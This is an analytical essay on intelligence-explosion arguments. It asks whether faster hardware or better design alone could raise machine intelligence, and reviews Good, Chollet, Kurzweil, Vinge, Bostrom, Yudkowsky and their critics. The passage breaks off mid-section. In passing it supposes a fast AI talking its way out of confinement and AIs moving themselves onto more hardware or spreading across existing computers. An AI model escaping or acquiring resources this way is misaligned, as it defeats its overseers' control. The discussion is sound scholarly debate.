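# Whether intelligence can grow substantially through better hardware or brain design alone

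## The question and the terms it turns on

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in machine intelligence, driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Some forecasts of an explosion assume that a mind can become far more intelligent through faster hardware or a better design. Critics answer that intelligence comes mostly from learning, which needs data, training and time. The two sides use the same few words for different things, so critics can easily end up objecting to a claim that the other side didn't make.

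### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

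The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument depends on repetition, which Good leaves implicit. One machine builds a better one, which builds a better one again, and Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote the steps out as premises: people will build human-level AI; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He grants that the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation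 and 2.5% in the one after, and if the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

Good's famous passage doesn't say what would be better about the better machine. Elsewhere in the paper, some of his remarks suggest hardware and others suggest learning. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost", and he imagined a machine improving itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. But he also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a huge artificial neural network, which an instructor would teach by reward and correction, much as one teaches a child. He declined to speculate about the machines after the first: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

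Later writers filled the gap in different ways, and sixty years after Good they still differ on what is supposed to explode. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes an AI that invests in more computing power, faster computers or better cognitive algorithms, and gets larger brains, faster brains or better mind designs in return. His list has no separate entry for more experience, though a better cognitive algorithm could be a better way of learning. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster computers design still faster ones. Either could happen without the other, and in his usage a mind that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. Ord adds that some recent mathematical models of the loop track how efficiently AI systems use computing power, so they describe a growing supply of AI labour rather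 than the growth of intelligence itself.

### A chess program and a child

Picture a chess program that learns, and a seven-year-old who has just joined a chess club.

The program and the child each have *hardware*, the physical parts that compute, which are chips in the program's case and neurons in the child's. Hardware is described by its speed, memory and size. Each also has an *architecture*, or design, which is the arrangement of its parts before it learns anything. The program's architecture is the number of layers of artificial neurons and which layer feeds which, while the child's is the layout of the brain and the pathways between its regions.

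Neither starts entirely blank. A *prior* is what a system assumes or tends to expect before it sees any data. Programmers usually give the program the rules of the game. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that no one is born knowing chess, but he thinks children are born expecting that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, that small numbers add up, and that space has a geometry. He places AI systems on a spectrum by how much they rely on priors. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is at one extreme because its engineers programmed its knowledge of chess into it. Systems that have hardly any priors and learn nearly everything from data are at the other.

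For our learners, the *data* are games, positions, results and, in the child's case, a coach's remarks. A *learning algorithm* is the rule by which experience changes a system so that it does better later. After a game, the program's learning algorithm adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron acts on another, so that moves that led to wins become a little more likely. When the child loses her queen, something in her brain makes comparable changes to the connections between neurons. *Training* is running the learning algorithm on data, perhaps millions of games for the program and a few winters of club evenings for the child.

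During the tournament, the program's weights no longer change, but it still computes, working through possible lines of play before it picks a move. This is *run-time computation*. With ten minutes instead of one, the program examines more lines, but its weights stay the same. The child also thinks harder when she has ten minutes, but she will remember the game afterwards, so in people training and run-time computation happen together. Chollet's formal account separates them into a training phase, in which a learning system produces a "skill program", and an evaluation phase, in which only the frozen skill program plays. He acknowledges that the separation is a conceptual device, since a child takes a real test with her whole learning system, not just a frozen skill program.

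Writers often count the learning algorithm as part of "design", which is a natural reading of the phrase "better mind designs". Distinguishing the learning algorithm from the architecture is useful because engineers can change the algorithm without changing the network's layout, and a better learning algorithm does not improve a system that has finished learning.

A *speed gain* means getting the same results faster. If the finished program runs on a chip that is twice as fast, it can choose the same move in half the time. A *quality gain* means solving problems that the earlier system could not have solved in any practical amount of time. A large enough speed gain can also be a quality gain, depending on how much time counts as practical. Good expected computers to reach pulse rates about a million times those of the brain. If thought sped up by the same factor, a century of thinking would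 take 53 minutes, and the faster mind could solve problems in under an hour that the slower mind could hardly solve in practice.

### Two meanings of intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some seventy definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet finds two ideas in that definition. They are capability, meaning how well a system performs across tasks, and adaptability, meaning how readily it picks up skills at tasks that nobody prepared it for. He argues that AI researchers had mostly measured capability while hoping for adaptability.

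It is easy to confuse skill with intelligence because the two go together in people. Someone who plays chess well must have used general abilities to learn it, so their skill is decent evidence of those abilities. This inference doesn't work for Deep Blue, because its engineers did the learning. Chollet says that such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

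His own definition makes intelligence the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Schematically, each task contributes

$$\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks. (The full version also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a learner that only sometimes reaches the required skill loses marks.) Chollet measures the quantities in the fraction by the length of computer programs. Take the shortest program that plays chess to the required standard. Priors are the share of that program which the untrained system already supplies. Experience adds up, step by step, how far each new piece of data shortens the part still missing. Generalization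 difficulty is the share that remains missing even when one has the untrained system and the simplest program that handles the training games perfectly. If that simplest program also copes with new games, the difficulty is zero and the task shows nothing about intelligence.

Suppose two learners reach the same standard on a task of equal value and equal generalization difficulty, and both take in experience worth 0.4. The coached learner started with priors of 0.6 and the uncoached learner with priors of 0.1. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 1.0 and 0.5, so the uncoached learner scores twice as high. The formula has no term for time or hardware, and Chollet discusses efficiency in time, computation and energy separately.

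A single upgrade can therefore raise intelligence in the sense of capability without changing it in Chollet's sense. If the finished chess program runs on a chip ten times as fast, under the same tournament clock, it examines more lines and should win more games. But its priors, architecture and learning algorithm have not changed. If it then learns draughts by training in the same way, it will need as many practice games as it would have on the old chip, though it will finish them sooner.

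Chollet gives a more extreme example, a lookup table that handles each new situation by finding the most similar one in its memory and repeating the action stored with it. With enough memory and examples, the table can master any video game. Its ability to generalize never improves, though, because it depends on the rule for judging similarity, which stays the same. Good raised a version of this problem in 1965, when he wrote that a chess machine would sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap and that this would be "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game so that memorized openings would be useless.

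Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and it has had a mixed reception. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that it handles the skills natural selection builds into animals, since we need not call an animal clever for performing a complicated inborn routine. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficiency at acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. The doubt seems fair. A program that could settle most open problems in mathematics but never learn anything more would itself have no intelligence by Chollet's measure, yet few people would want to call it unintelligent.

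Good's argument may not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Chalmers shows that one can restate the argument without the word "intelligence". It needs only a capacity, such as programming ability, that grows along with the ability to build systems that have more of it, and a link from that capacity to the things people care about. A machine might meet this condition by being very good at designing machines, however slowly it had learned to do so. This leaves open whether its design ability could keep improving without further learning.

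### Three readings of "hardware or design alone"

The word "alone" is the awkward one. Something has to stay fixed while the hardware or the design improves, and people fix different things.

- *The trained-mind reading.* A mind that has already learned gets better hardware, and what it has learned stays fixed. The finished chess program moves to a faster chip, or a grandmaster's brain starts to run at ten times its normal speed.
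- *The no-learning reading.* A mind gets better hardware or a better design and never learns at all. A network with its starting weights untouched sits on the largest computer in the world, or a superb brain grows up without experience of any kind.
- *The same-data reading.* A mind learns from the same data as before, but with better hardware or a better design. Two children with different brains attend the same lessons, or two networks, one of them larger, train on the same million games. What might rise here is *sample efficiency*, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data.

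The grandmaster has thirty years of chess experience. If running her brain faster makes her much stronger, we learn how much more she can get from that experience by thinking more, but nothing about a brain that has no such experience.

A negative result in one case does not settle the others either. Suppose that the untrained network plays hopelessly on any computer, however large. A larger or better-arranged network might still learn more from each game once training begins. Extra computation might also help if it were used to study each practice game more thoroughly rather than to play more games. Even if both were true, a program that had already finished training would not get stronger because a better-designed rival learned more from the same games.

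Deep Blue complicates the no-learning reading of the question. It played better chess than the world champion using knowledge written in from the start, so in one sense the answer is yes. But people had learned that chess before they wrote it in. A believer in design has to show that a designer could build in knowledge nobody had first acquired from experience, or that a good enough mind could do without it. The extreme case is an *oracle*, a mind that could answer any question by thought alone.

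Chalmers mentions running emulated human brains, meaning close computer simulations of them, on faster hardware. An emulated adult would already be a trained mind, and Chalmers doubts that emulating brains more accurately would, beyond a certain point, make them more intelligent. For AI that comes out of machine learning, he expects people to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. A better algorithm could yield more from the same data. Extending the process means more training and quite possibly more data, so it doesn't count as hardware or design alone under any reading of the phrase.

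Critics reply that intelligence comes from learning, which directly addresses the claim that better hardware or design could raise intelligence without any learning. To rule out large gains from making a grandmaster think faster, they must also assume that extra thinking soon exhausts what she has already learned. The case of a better-designed pupil requires a different assumption, that the lessons limit how much is learned rather than the pupil.

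How long each generation of Good's loop takes also depends on the reading. Moving a trained system to a faster machine might take an afternoon, once the faster machine exists. But a new architecture has to be trained before anyone can tell whether it is an improvement.

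## What Singularitarian and transhumanist writers claimed

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including those of the brain. Singularitarians share much of that outlook but care most about one event, the Singularity, when minds more intelligent than any human's take over invention and the future stops being predictable. The word "Singularitarian" goes back to 1991, when Mark Potts, a member of an early transhumanist group called the Extropians, used it for anyone who believed in the Singularity. In 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles* and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the word came to mean someone who works to bring the Singularity about safely.

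The writers whom critics label Singularitarian or transhumanist never agreed on what would make a machine superhuman. Some based their forecasts mainly on computing power. Others thought this overlooked what mattered, and a few said so before most outside critics did.

### Matching the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to forecasting AI from hardware. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, because robot vision programs already did some of its work. He estimated that a human retina detects edges or movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100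 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) instructions a second. Based on the trend in computer prices, he expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

A machine with that much power could still be useless without the right program, but Moravec argued that software keeps pace with hardware. If so, the date for the hardware is roughly the date for the AI. In his account, AI stalled between the 1960s and 1990 because researchers spent the whole period on computers that ran about a million instructions a second. When the power available to them began to double every year in the 1990s, researchers began to make progress on problems that had looked hopeless. The pattern he described may well be real, but it doesn't show why the programs improved. A faster computer lets a program do more computation on each problem, and it also lets researchers run more experiments and train the program on more data.

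Moravec expected his machines to learn. In *Robot* (1999), he forecast generations of robots, each with more computing power than the last. The second, with about the computing power of a mouse's brain, would adjust its behaviour after success and failure. The third, with about that of a monkey's, would rehearse a task in simulation before trying it, and so would need less practice in the real world. This puts him closest to the same-data reading.

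The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He put the brain's computing power at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020, and dated the Singularity to 2045. His figure for the brain is a hundred times Moravec's, but that is a difference of fewer than seven doublings, or only about ten years if computing power doubles every eighteen months.

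Kurzweil wrote that computing power would not create AI by itself, and he proposed to develop the software by studying the brain. Scanners would record its structure in ever finer detail, researchers would turn the recordings into working models of one region after another, and by the mid-2020s they would have a usable model of human intelligence. The neuroscientist David Linden objected in *The Singularity Is Far* (2011) that Kurzweil confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it. The data might grow exponentially while understanding grew slowly. This is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates, but not to doubt that a working model of the brain would be intelligent.

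Kurzweil also gave learning a larger role than his reputation suggests. He estimated that the compressed genome holds 30 to 100 million bytes, far too little to specify an adult brain, and he attributed the difference to the brain's interaction with a complicated world. He thought machines would change how often the learning has to happen. His own company had spent years training a computer to recognize continuous speech, and afterwards any customer could load the result in seconds, whereas every child has to learn to understand speech afresh. His claim therefore fits the trained-mind reading, in which the training happens once and faster hardware and easy copying then make it more useful. His forecast that people would one day upload their minds, by scanning a particular brain and running it on a computer, fits the same reading, since the scanned brain would already have learned from experience.

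### "Pixie dust"

The early objection to these claims was that processing power does not produce software. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made it in *One-Half of a Manifesto* (2000). He observed that as processors got faster and memory got cheaper, programs became slower and more bloated until they had used up the improvement. Large programs also remained brittle, so a small mistake could crash them. Lanier saw no sign that programmers were learning to write the enormous, reliable programs that a superhuman machine would presumably need. In *IEEE Spectrum*'s *Tech Luminaries Address Singularity* (2008), the psychologist Steven Pinker likewise said that sheer processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems."

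Kurzweil replied that critics of this kind were attacking a claim he had not made, since he had always treated hardware as necessary but not sufficient, and that software improves too. By his account, a speech recognition program in 1985 cost $5,000, knew 1,000 words and took its user three hours to train. In 2000 a much more accurate one cost $50, knew 100,000 words and took five minutes to train. In *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), a reply to the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, he added the example of a benchmark problem in production planning, which could be solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

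The planning example shows that software doesn't always lag behind. But mathematicians in 1988 already knew how to state that problem and solve it slowly, so later work only had to speed up a known method. Nobody had even a slow method for general intelligence. Lanier's objection is weaker against a program that learns, because its programmers don't have to write most of its knowledge by hand. They need a learning algorithm, an architecture and a lot of data, and faster chips don't supply the data.

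### Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term "Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four ways it might come about: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, people might join themselves closely enough to computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and added in a later printing that the fourth does too, indirectly.

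Vinge also based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But he used the hardware trend more cautiously than Moravec. He expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so that superhuman machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. On this view, the date when hardware matches the brain is only the earliest plausible date for AI.

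Vinge was also unsure when hardware would match the brain. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short. At one doubling every eighteen months, closing that gap would take about fifty years. Vinge thought that in this case hardware might level off first, because chip designs would become too complicated for people to manage and engineers would fail to automate the work. So even a forecast based on hardware depends on chip-design software continuing to improve.

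Vinge's essay distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and he thought even this could be dangerous, because a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would eventually talk his way out. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking, and the difference seemed to him profound. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight, though he allowed that the result might be different if the mind were rewired first. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, and he thought the strong one was a better guide to what would follow.

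Vinge, one of the founders of the genre, was already saying in 1993 that speed is not enough. Weak superhumanity fits the trained-mind reading. Strong superhumanity is a claim about design, and Vinge did not say whether the rewired mind keeps what it knew or has to learn everything again. The same-data reading fits strong superhumanity best, if only because nothing in the essay suggests a mind that never learns.

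He also differed from Moravec and Kurzweil on timing. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he classed their books as describing a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and has no agreed beginning or end. Some readers may instead remember Kurzweil as predicting a sudden explosion.

### Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Salamon

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, replaced Vinge's two categories with three. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organized so that together they far outperform any existing mind or institution across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom thought that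 each kind could eventually build the other two, so it might not matter much in the long run which came first.

Bostrom's example of speed superintelligence is an emulated human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This example starts with a mind that is already trained, and so, for the most part, does collective superintelligence, which puts existing minds to work together. Only quality superintelligence requires a different sort of mind. Bostrom supported that idea mostly by comparing people with other animals, and people who lack a particular mental ability with those who have it. These comparisons make it plausible that better designs exist, but they don't show how much experience a better-designed mind would need before it became useful.

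In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom wrote that copying the brain's way of working would require powerful hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. He thought the input was the easy part, and that cameras, microphones and a robot body would supply it. In *Superintelligence*, he wrote that the capacity to learn has to be part of the core design of any general intelligence. He also expected a machine that could read well to gain a lot of ability quickly from what people had already put on the internet. He therefore treated experience as essential, but assumed that plenty of it would be already collected and easy to use.

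Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at the Singularity Institute, listed the advantages of machine minds in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). A machine can have more computing resources than fit in a skull, send internal signals faster, and carry out longer chains of sequential steps. Its owners can copy it, and the copies can share the same goals. It can also edit its own code, and it might reason with fewer human biases. Most of these advantages improve a mind that already works, so they too come under the trained-mind reading, except for code editing, which could change the design.

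Like Kurzweil, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that more hardware does not by itself give us machine intelligence, but they put more emphasis on data. They argued that the greatest leaps in speech recognition and machine translation had come from huge collections of speech and text that people had transcribed or translated, not from faster hardware or cleverer hand-written rules. On their account, data explained much of the improvement that Kurzweil had offered, in his favourite example, as evidence that software advances.

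Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, collected objections in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) and invited readers to add their own. It appeared on LessWrong, a web forum where several of these writers debated. One objector, the physicist David Deutsch, saw nothing special about AI in a world that already has billions of human minds. The reply in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* was that speed, copying and shared goals would be transformative on their own. This argument does not require the machine to be better designed than a person.

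Readers of the thread criticized two weak points. Morendil doubted that an AI could edit itself as easily as people imagine. A mind may be able to hold seven items in working memory without any line of code that sets the limit at seven, so there may be no number to raise. Another reader, antigonus, complained that Bostrom moved from human-level AI to superintelligence without any argument about software. A machine with an IQ of 180 might be much better than people at building one with an IQ of 190, and still take longer to do it than people took to build the first machine. The complaint seems right about Bostrom's early paper. *Superintelligence* has a whole chapter on how hard each further improvement might be, which is some evidence that he came to agree.

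### The expert who turns up for work

Two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, defended the hardware route more openly than any of the others. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011), they respond to Anders Sandberg, another transhumanist writer, who had asked what would most limit the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself. Sandberg's candidates were economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. By including the gathering of empirical information, Sandberg raised the critics' point about experience from within the movement.

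Loosemore and Goertzel said the explosion begins when a machine is "sufficiently well qualified" to work at an AI laboratory, so they didn't count the years people spend building and training it. They had in mind a machine of human-level intelligence that understands its own design, and they asked whether it could reach a hundred or a thousand times that level. They distinguished thinking faster from thinking more deeply, and said that speed is the more reliable of the two because greater depth might run into limits that nobody yet understands. If the thousandfold gain were all speed, a machine could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

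Several of the arguments made by singularitarian and transhumanist writers treat intelligence as a trained mind that can be sped up or copied. They argued that if a machine's software proved too hard to improve, the machine could instead find hardware that runs a thousand times as fast. Signals between neurons take about a millisecond, so they thought there was plenty of room for faster hardware. And because one trained expert can be copied any number of times, a laboratory could have a whole community of experts at once. They granted that copying would be slow at first if each machine needed a supercomputer, since the world could perhaps build hundreds of supercomputers quickly but not a million.

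The need to learn from experience was a harder objection for these writers to answer. They thought the quickest way for a machine to become more intelligent was to move itself onto faster hardware. But to do that it would have to set up a laboratory and run experiments on chips, some of which might be slow, so even a plan that changes only the hardware has to wait for new facts about the world. They replied that research laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that experiments take too long. They thought it would be an odd coincidence if science had reached the limits of its talent and its experiments at the same moment, and concluded that there must be faster ways to experiment that more thinkers would find.

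I think the argument establishes less than they wanted.

A few more scientists, or somewhat faster ones, would probably speed up research today. But minds a thousand times as fast would not necessarily get results a thousand times as fast, because slow experiments would begin to hold them up long before they reached that speed. Loosemore and Goertzel partly conceded this when they wrote that nobody can know in advance how much research extra intelligence can speed up.

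### A quarrel inside the camp

Yudkowsky once believed that faster hardware could drive an intelligence explosion. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen if computing speeds doubled every eighteen months and computers were doing the research. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, to play much of a role. He expected better algorithms to bring larger returns. He also thought that an AI would be more likely to spread onto existing computers than to wait for a factory to produce a new generation of chips, and he noted that the speed at which a processor carries out sequential steps had barely risen since 2004. More recent authors treat hardware and software improvements as separate processes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for example, distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production.

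He gave speed some weight. Processors already run long sequences of steps far faster than brains do, so he expected very fast thinking to arrive at some stage. But he thought an AI that needed enormous hardware to think at all would have the most to gain from better algorithms. His main evidence that better designs help came from the evolution of the human brain. He also stated the same-data reading about as boldly as anyone has. He saw a strong case that people make very poor use of the evidence they have already gathered, and on this view a better mind would get much more out of it.

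In the comments under lukeprog's post, a user named jacob_cannell took the opposite position, defending an explosion that is "just hardware driven". He argued that once a machine can run any program, further hardware makes only a quantitative difference, because memory limits the program's size and performance limits its speed. Even so, he said, human-level AI could quickly lead to an explosion if people sped it up a million times and made trillions of copies.

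The comment's author agreed with the critics about learning. He wrote that the brain limits human intelligence but acquired knowledge determines it, just as hardware limits a chess program and software determines how it plays. A person can believe that intelligence comes mostly from learning and still expect hardware to produce an intelligence explosion, provided that the learning has already happened, because a fast machine that already has the knowledge would be very valuable, as would every copy of it.

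### What they claimed and what critics attributed to them

Few of these writers, if any, claimed that processing power solves problems by itself, which is the view Pinker mocked. Kurzweil, Muehlhauser and Salamon all denied it in print, and Vinge expected the software to be difficult. Moravec came closest, because he trusted that software would follow hardware, but even he thought people would have to write it. The critics had better reason to object to the dates. Kurzweil and Vinge both based their timetables largely on hardware while admitting that hardware was only part of what was needed, so a reader who remembered only the timetable could easily conclude that they thought hardware was enough.

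Singularitarian and transhumanist writers usually claimed that a mind that had already learned would achieve far more if it ran faster or in many copies. Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in different ways, made the bolder claim that a better design would produce a qualitatively superior mind. None of these writers defended the view that better hardware or design would be enough without learning, so critics who answer that intelligence requires learning are mostly repeating what the writers already assumed.

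A commenter called lessdazed objected in lukeprog's thread that intelligence requires experience and learning, which limits how fast even a machine can improve itself. This objection has force against the bolder claim, because a new architecture needs training, but it hardly applies to jacob_cannell's explosion, in which the machines keep what they know. Bostrom answered that the material to learn from would already be on the internet, while Loosemore and Goertzel had excluded training from their question at the outset. Neither answer includes an estimate of how long the second machine would spend learning before it could begin work on the third.

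## What a mind gains from running faster or longer

Kurzweil, Bostrom, Loosemore and Goertzel mostly wrote about minds that had finished learning and then got better hardware. Nobody disputes that faster hardware would make such a mind think faster, but people disagree about how often it would also make it think better.

### The sped-up dog

Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind faster would ever produce a human insight. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) used this remark to argue against an intelligence explosion. He expected machines to outdo people within 30 or 40 years, and denied only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. People need many years of experience and training to become intelligent, and he doubted that a higher clock speed would let a machine skip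 them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes the stronger claim that no dog will ever beat a decent human chess player, however fast it thinks.

The dog has never learned chess, and its brain may be unable to learn it. Thinking faster fixes neither problem, so the example does show that some failures are not caused by a lack of time. Hutter (2012) makes a similar point in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, observing that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But we can infer little from the dog about a grandmaster, who already knows chess, has the right sort of brain for it, and often loses because he or she is short of time.

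Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to Walsh that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would get a higher IQ. This is true of some test-takers. Suppose two people each miss ten questions out of forty. The first ran out of time before reaching the last ten, while the second tried all forty but couldn't see the pattern in ten of them. Doubling their speed would help the first person a lot but might not help the second at all. The dog in Walsh's argument resembles the second person. Yampolskiy's reply shows that a common measure of intelligence rewards speed, but not that speed can replace an ability the mind lacks.

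Yampolskiy also suggested that a dog might learn to play a decent game if somebody could train it for thousands of years. Perhaps it would, but that dog would be getting thousands of years of lessons as well as faster hardware. If the dog's brain were sped up and its trainer's were not, the dog would spend nearly all of each lesson waiting for the trainer.

Yampolskiy's best example is an old Intel 286 processor, which is too slow to recognize speech as someone talks but could do so if it ran fast enough. Speed adds a new ability here because live speech has to be processed as it arrives. But someone still has to supply the speech-recognition program, and a dog's mind has no chess program to speed up. Yampolskiy admits that arguments about the dog are speculation until someone can experiment on an accurate simulation of one.

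In *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain or a dog's brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He noted that any person of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper. By following simple written rules, the person could carry out any computation that a computer can. This raises the question of whether anyone could think anything with enough speed and paper.

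Yudkowsky gives the standard answer. Someone who cannot understand linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. They would still not understand linear algebra, because nothing in their own brain would represent it. He adds that an immortal mouse could, in theory, run the same simulation. *Complexity no Bar to AI* imagines an ant doing this with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, and asks how the ant came to be set up to use the notebooks so well. That question seems more damaging, because the rules for simulating von Neumann would have to include a description of him, which the person can't get by writing faster.

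### Fast thinking in a slow world

Hutter explores Chalmers's distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion by imagining an agent in an environment and changing the speed of one or both. If both run twice as fast, their interaction stays the same. The inhabitants of a simulated world would not notice that the whole simulation had moved to a faster computer unless they could observe the world outside.

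If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. An agent that speeds up alone has longer to think about each observation, but from its point of view the observations arrive more slowly. Hutter expects the extra thought to improve the agent's decisions, though he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. Sandberg (2018) similarly warns that fast decisions may not be better, because the system may make them with little data. He sees speed as valuable for productivity and for getting results early enough to be useful.

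Running a mind faster lets it take more successive steps in the same time, which adding helpers cannot do. Yudkowsky treats time as the chance for events to happen one after another. Nobody could invent the jet engine and the internal combustion engine at the same moment, because the later invention built on the earlier one. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in about a second takes at most a hundred successive steps, even if billions of neurons work on each. He estimates that if people had talked without a pause for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks. A single 2013 processor gets through about 10<sup>14</sup> successive events in a day, though each is far simpler than a remark.

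Yudkowsky compares speeding up a single mind with having many people work in parallel. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a World Team. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people combine their thinking badly. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussion forum during the game, which weakens the evidence. Copies of one machine might work together much better than 5,000 voters, because they could share a skill directly. The difference between a faster mind and more minds still matters for hardware, because for two decades chip makers have found it easier to add processors than to make each one faster.

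Even a mind that runs a thousand times as fast has to wait for things that don't. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which the researchers spend six thinking and four waiting for experiments. If they thought a thousand times as fast, they would finish the thinking in about an hour, and the project would take four weeks and an hour. That is about 2.5 times as fast as before. In general, if thinking takes up a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

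$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If researchers spend 60% of a project thinking (*s* = 0.6), thinking ten times as fast makes the project 2.2 times as fast. A further hundredfold increase in thinking speed raises this only to about 2.5, which is the limit. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies the same arithmetic to computer programs. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a program's work, the program can run at most ten times as fast. The result depends heavily on *s*. If researchers spent 99.9% of a project thinking, thinking a thousand times as fast would make the project 500 times as fast.

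Different fields have very different values of *s*. Yudkowsky puts theoretical mathematics at one end, where the speed of human thought is almost the only limit on progress, and high-energy physics and parts of astronomy at the other. He says that astronomers who thought twice as fast but were otherwise the same would just be more frustrated by the limits on telescope time. For the fields in between, he points out that most laboratories close at night so the researchers can sleep, while an observatory would never leave its telescope idle. So in most fields, the researchers probably limit progress more than the equipment does.

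This is good evidence about modest speed gains. A laboratory that closes at night could use researchers who didn't sleep, but it may not have enough equipment to keep up with researchers who think a thousand times as fast, since it was equipped for people. Yudkowsky replies that once instruments become the bottleneck, investment will move towards faster instruments. He also concedes that building an instrument takes much longer than rewriting a program, so waiting for instruments could take up most of the time in an otherwise quick intelligence explosion. A later section covers how much a mind could learn without the experiments that need those instruments.

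### A million times more search

Even on problems that involve no waiting, extra speed often brings a less than proportional gain, because the number of possibilities to consider grows faster than the computer's speed.

A machine that solves a puzzle by trying every combination of 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion combinations to try. Each additional choice doubles the work, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so a machine a million times as fast can try every combination of 60 choices in the same time. The work grows faster in chess. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by 35. A million times as much computation lets a player look about four moves further ahead (log 1,000,000 ÷ log 35 ≈ 3.9), or two for each side.

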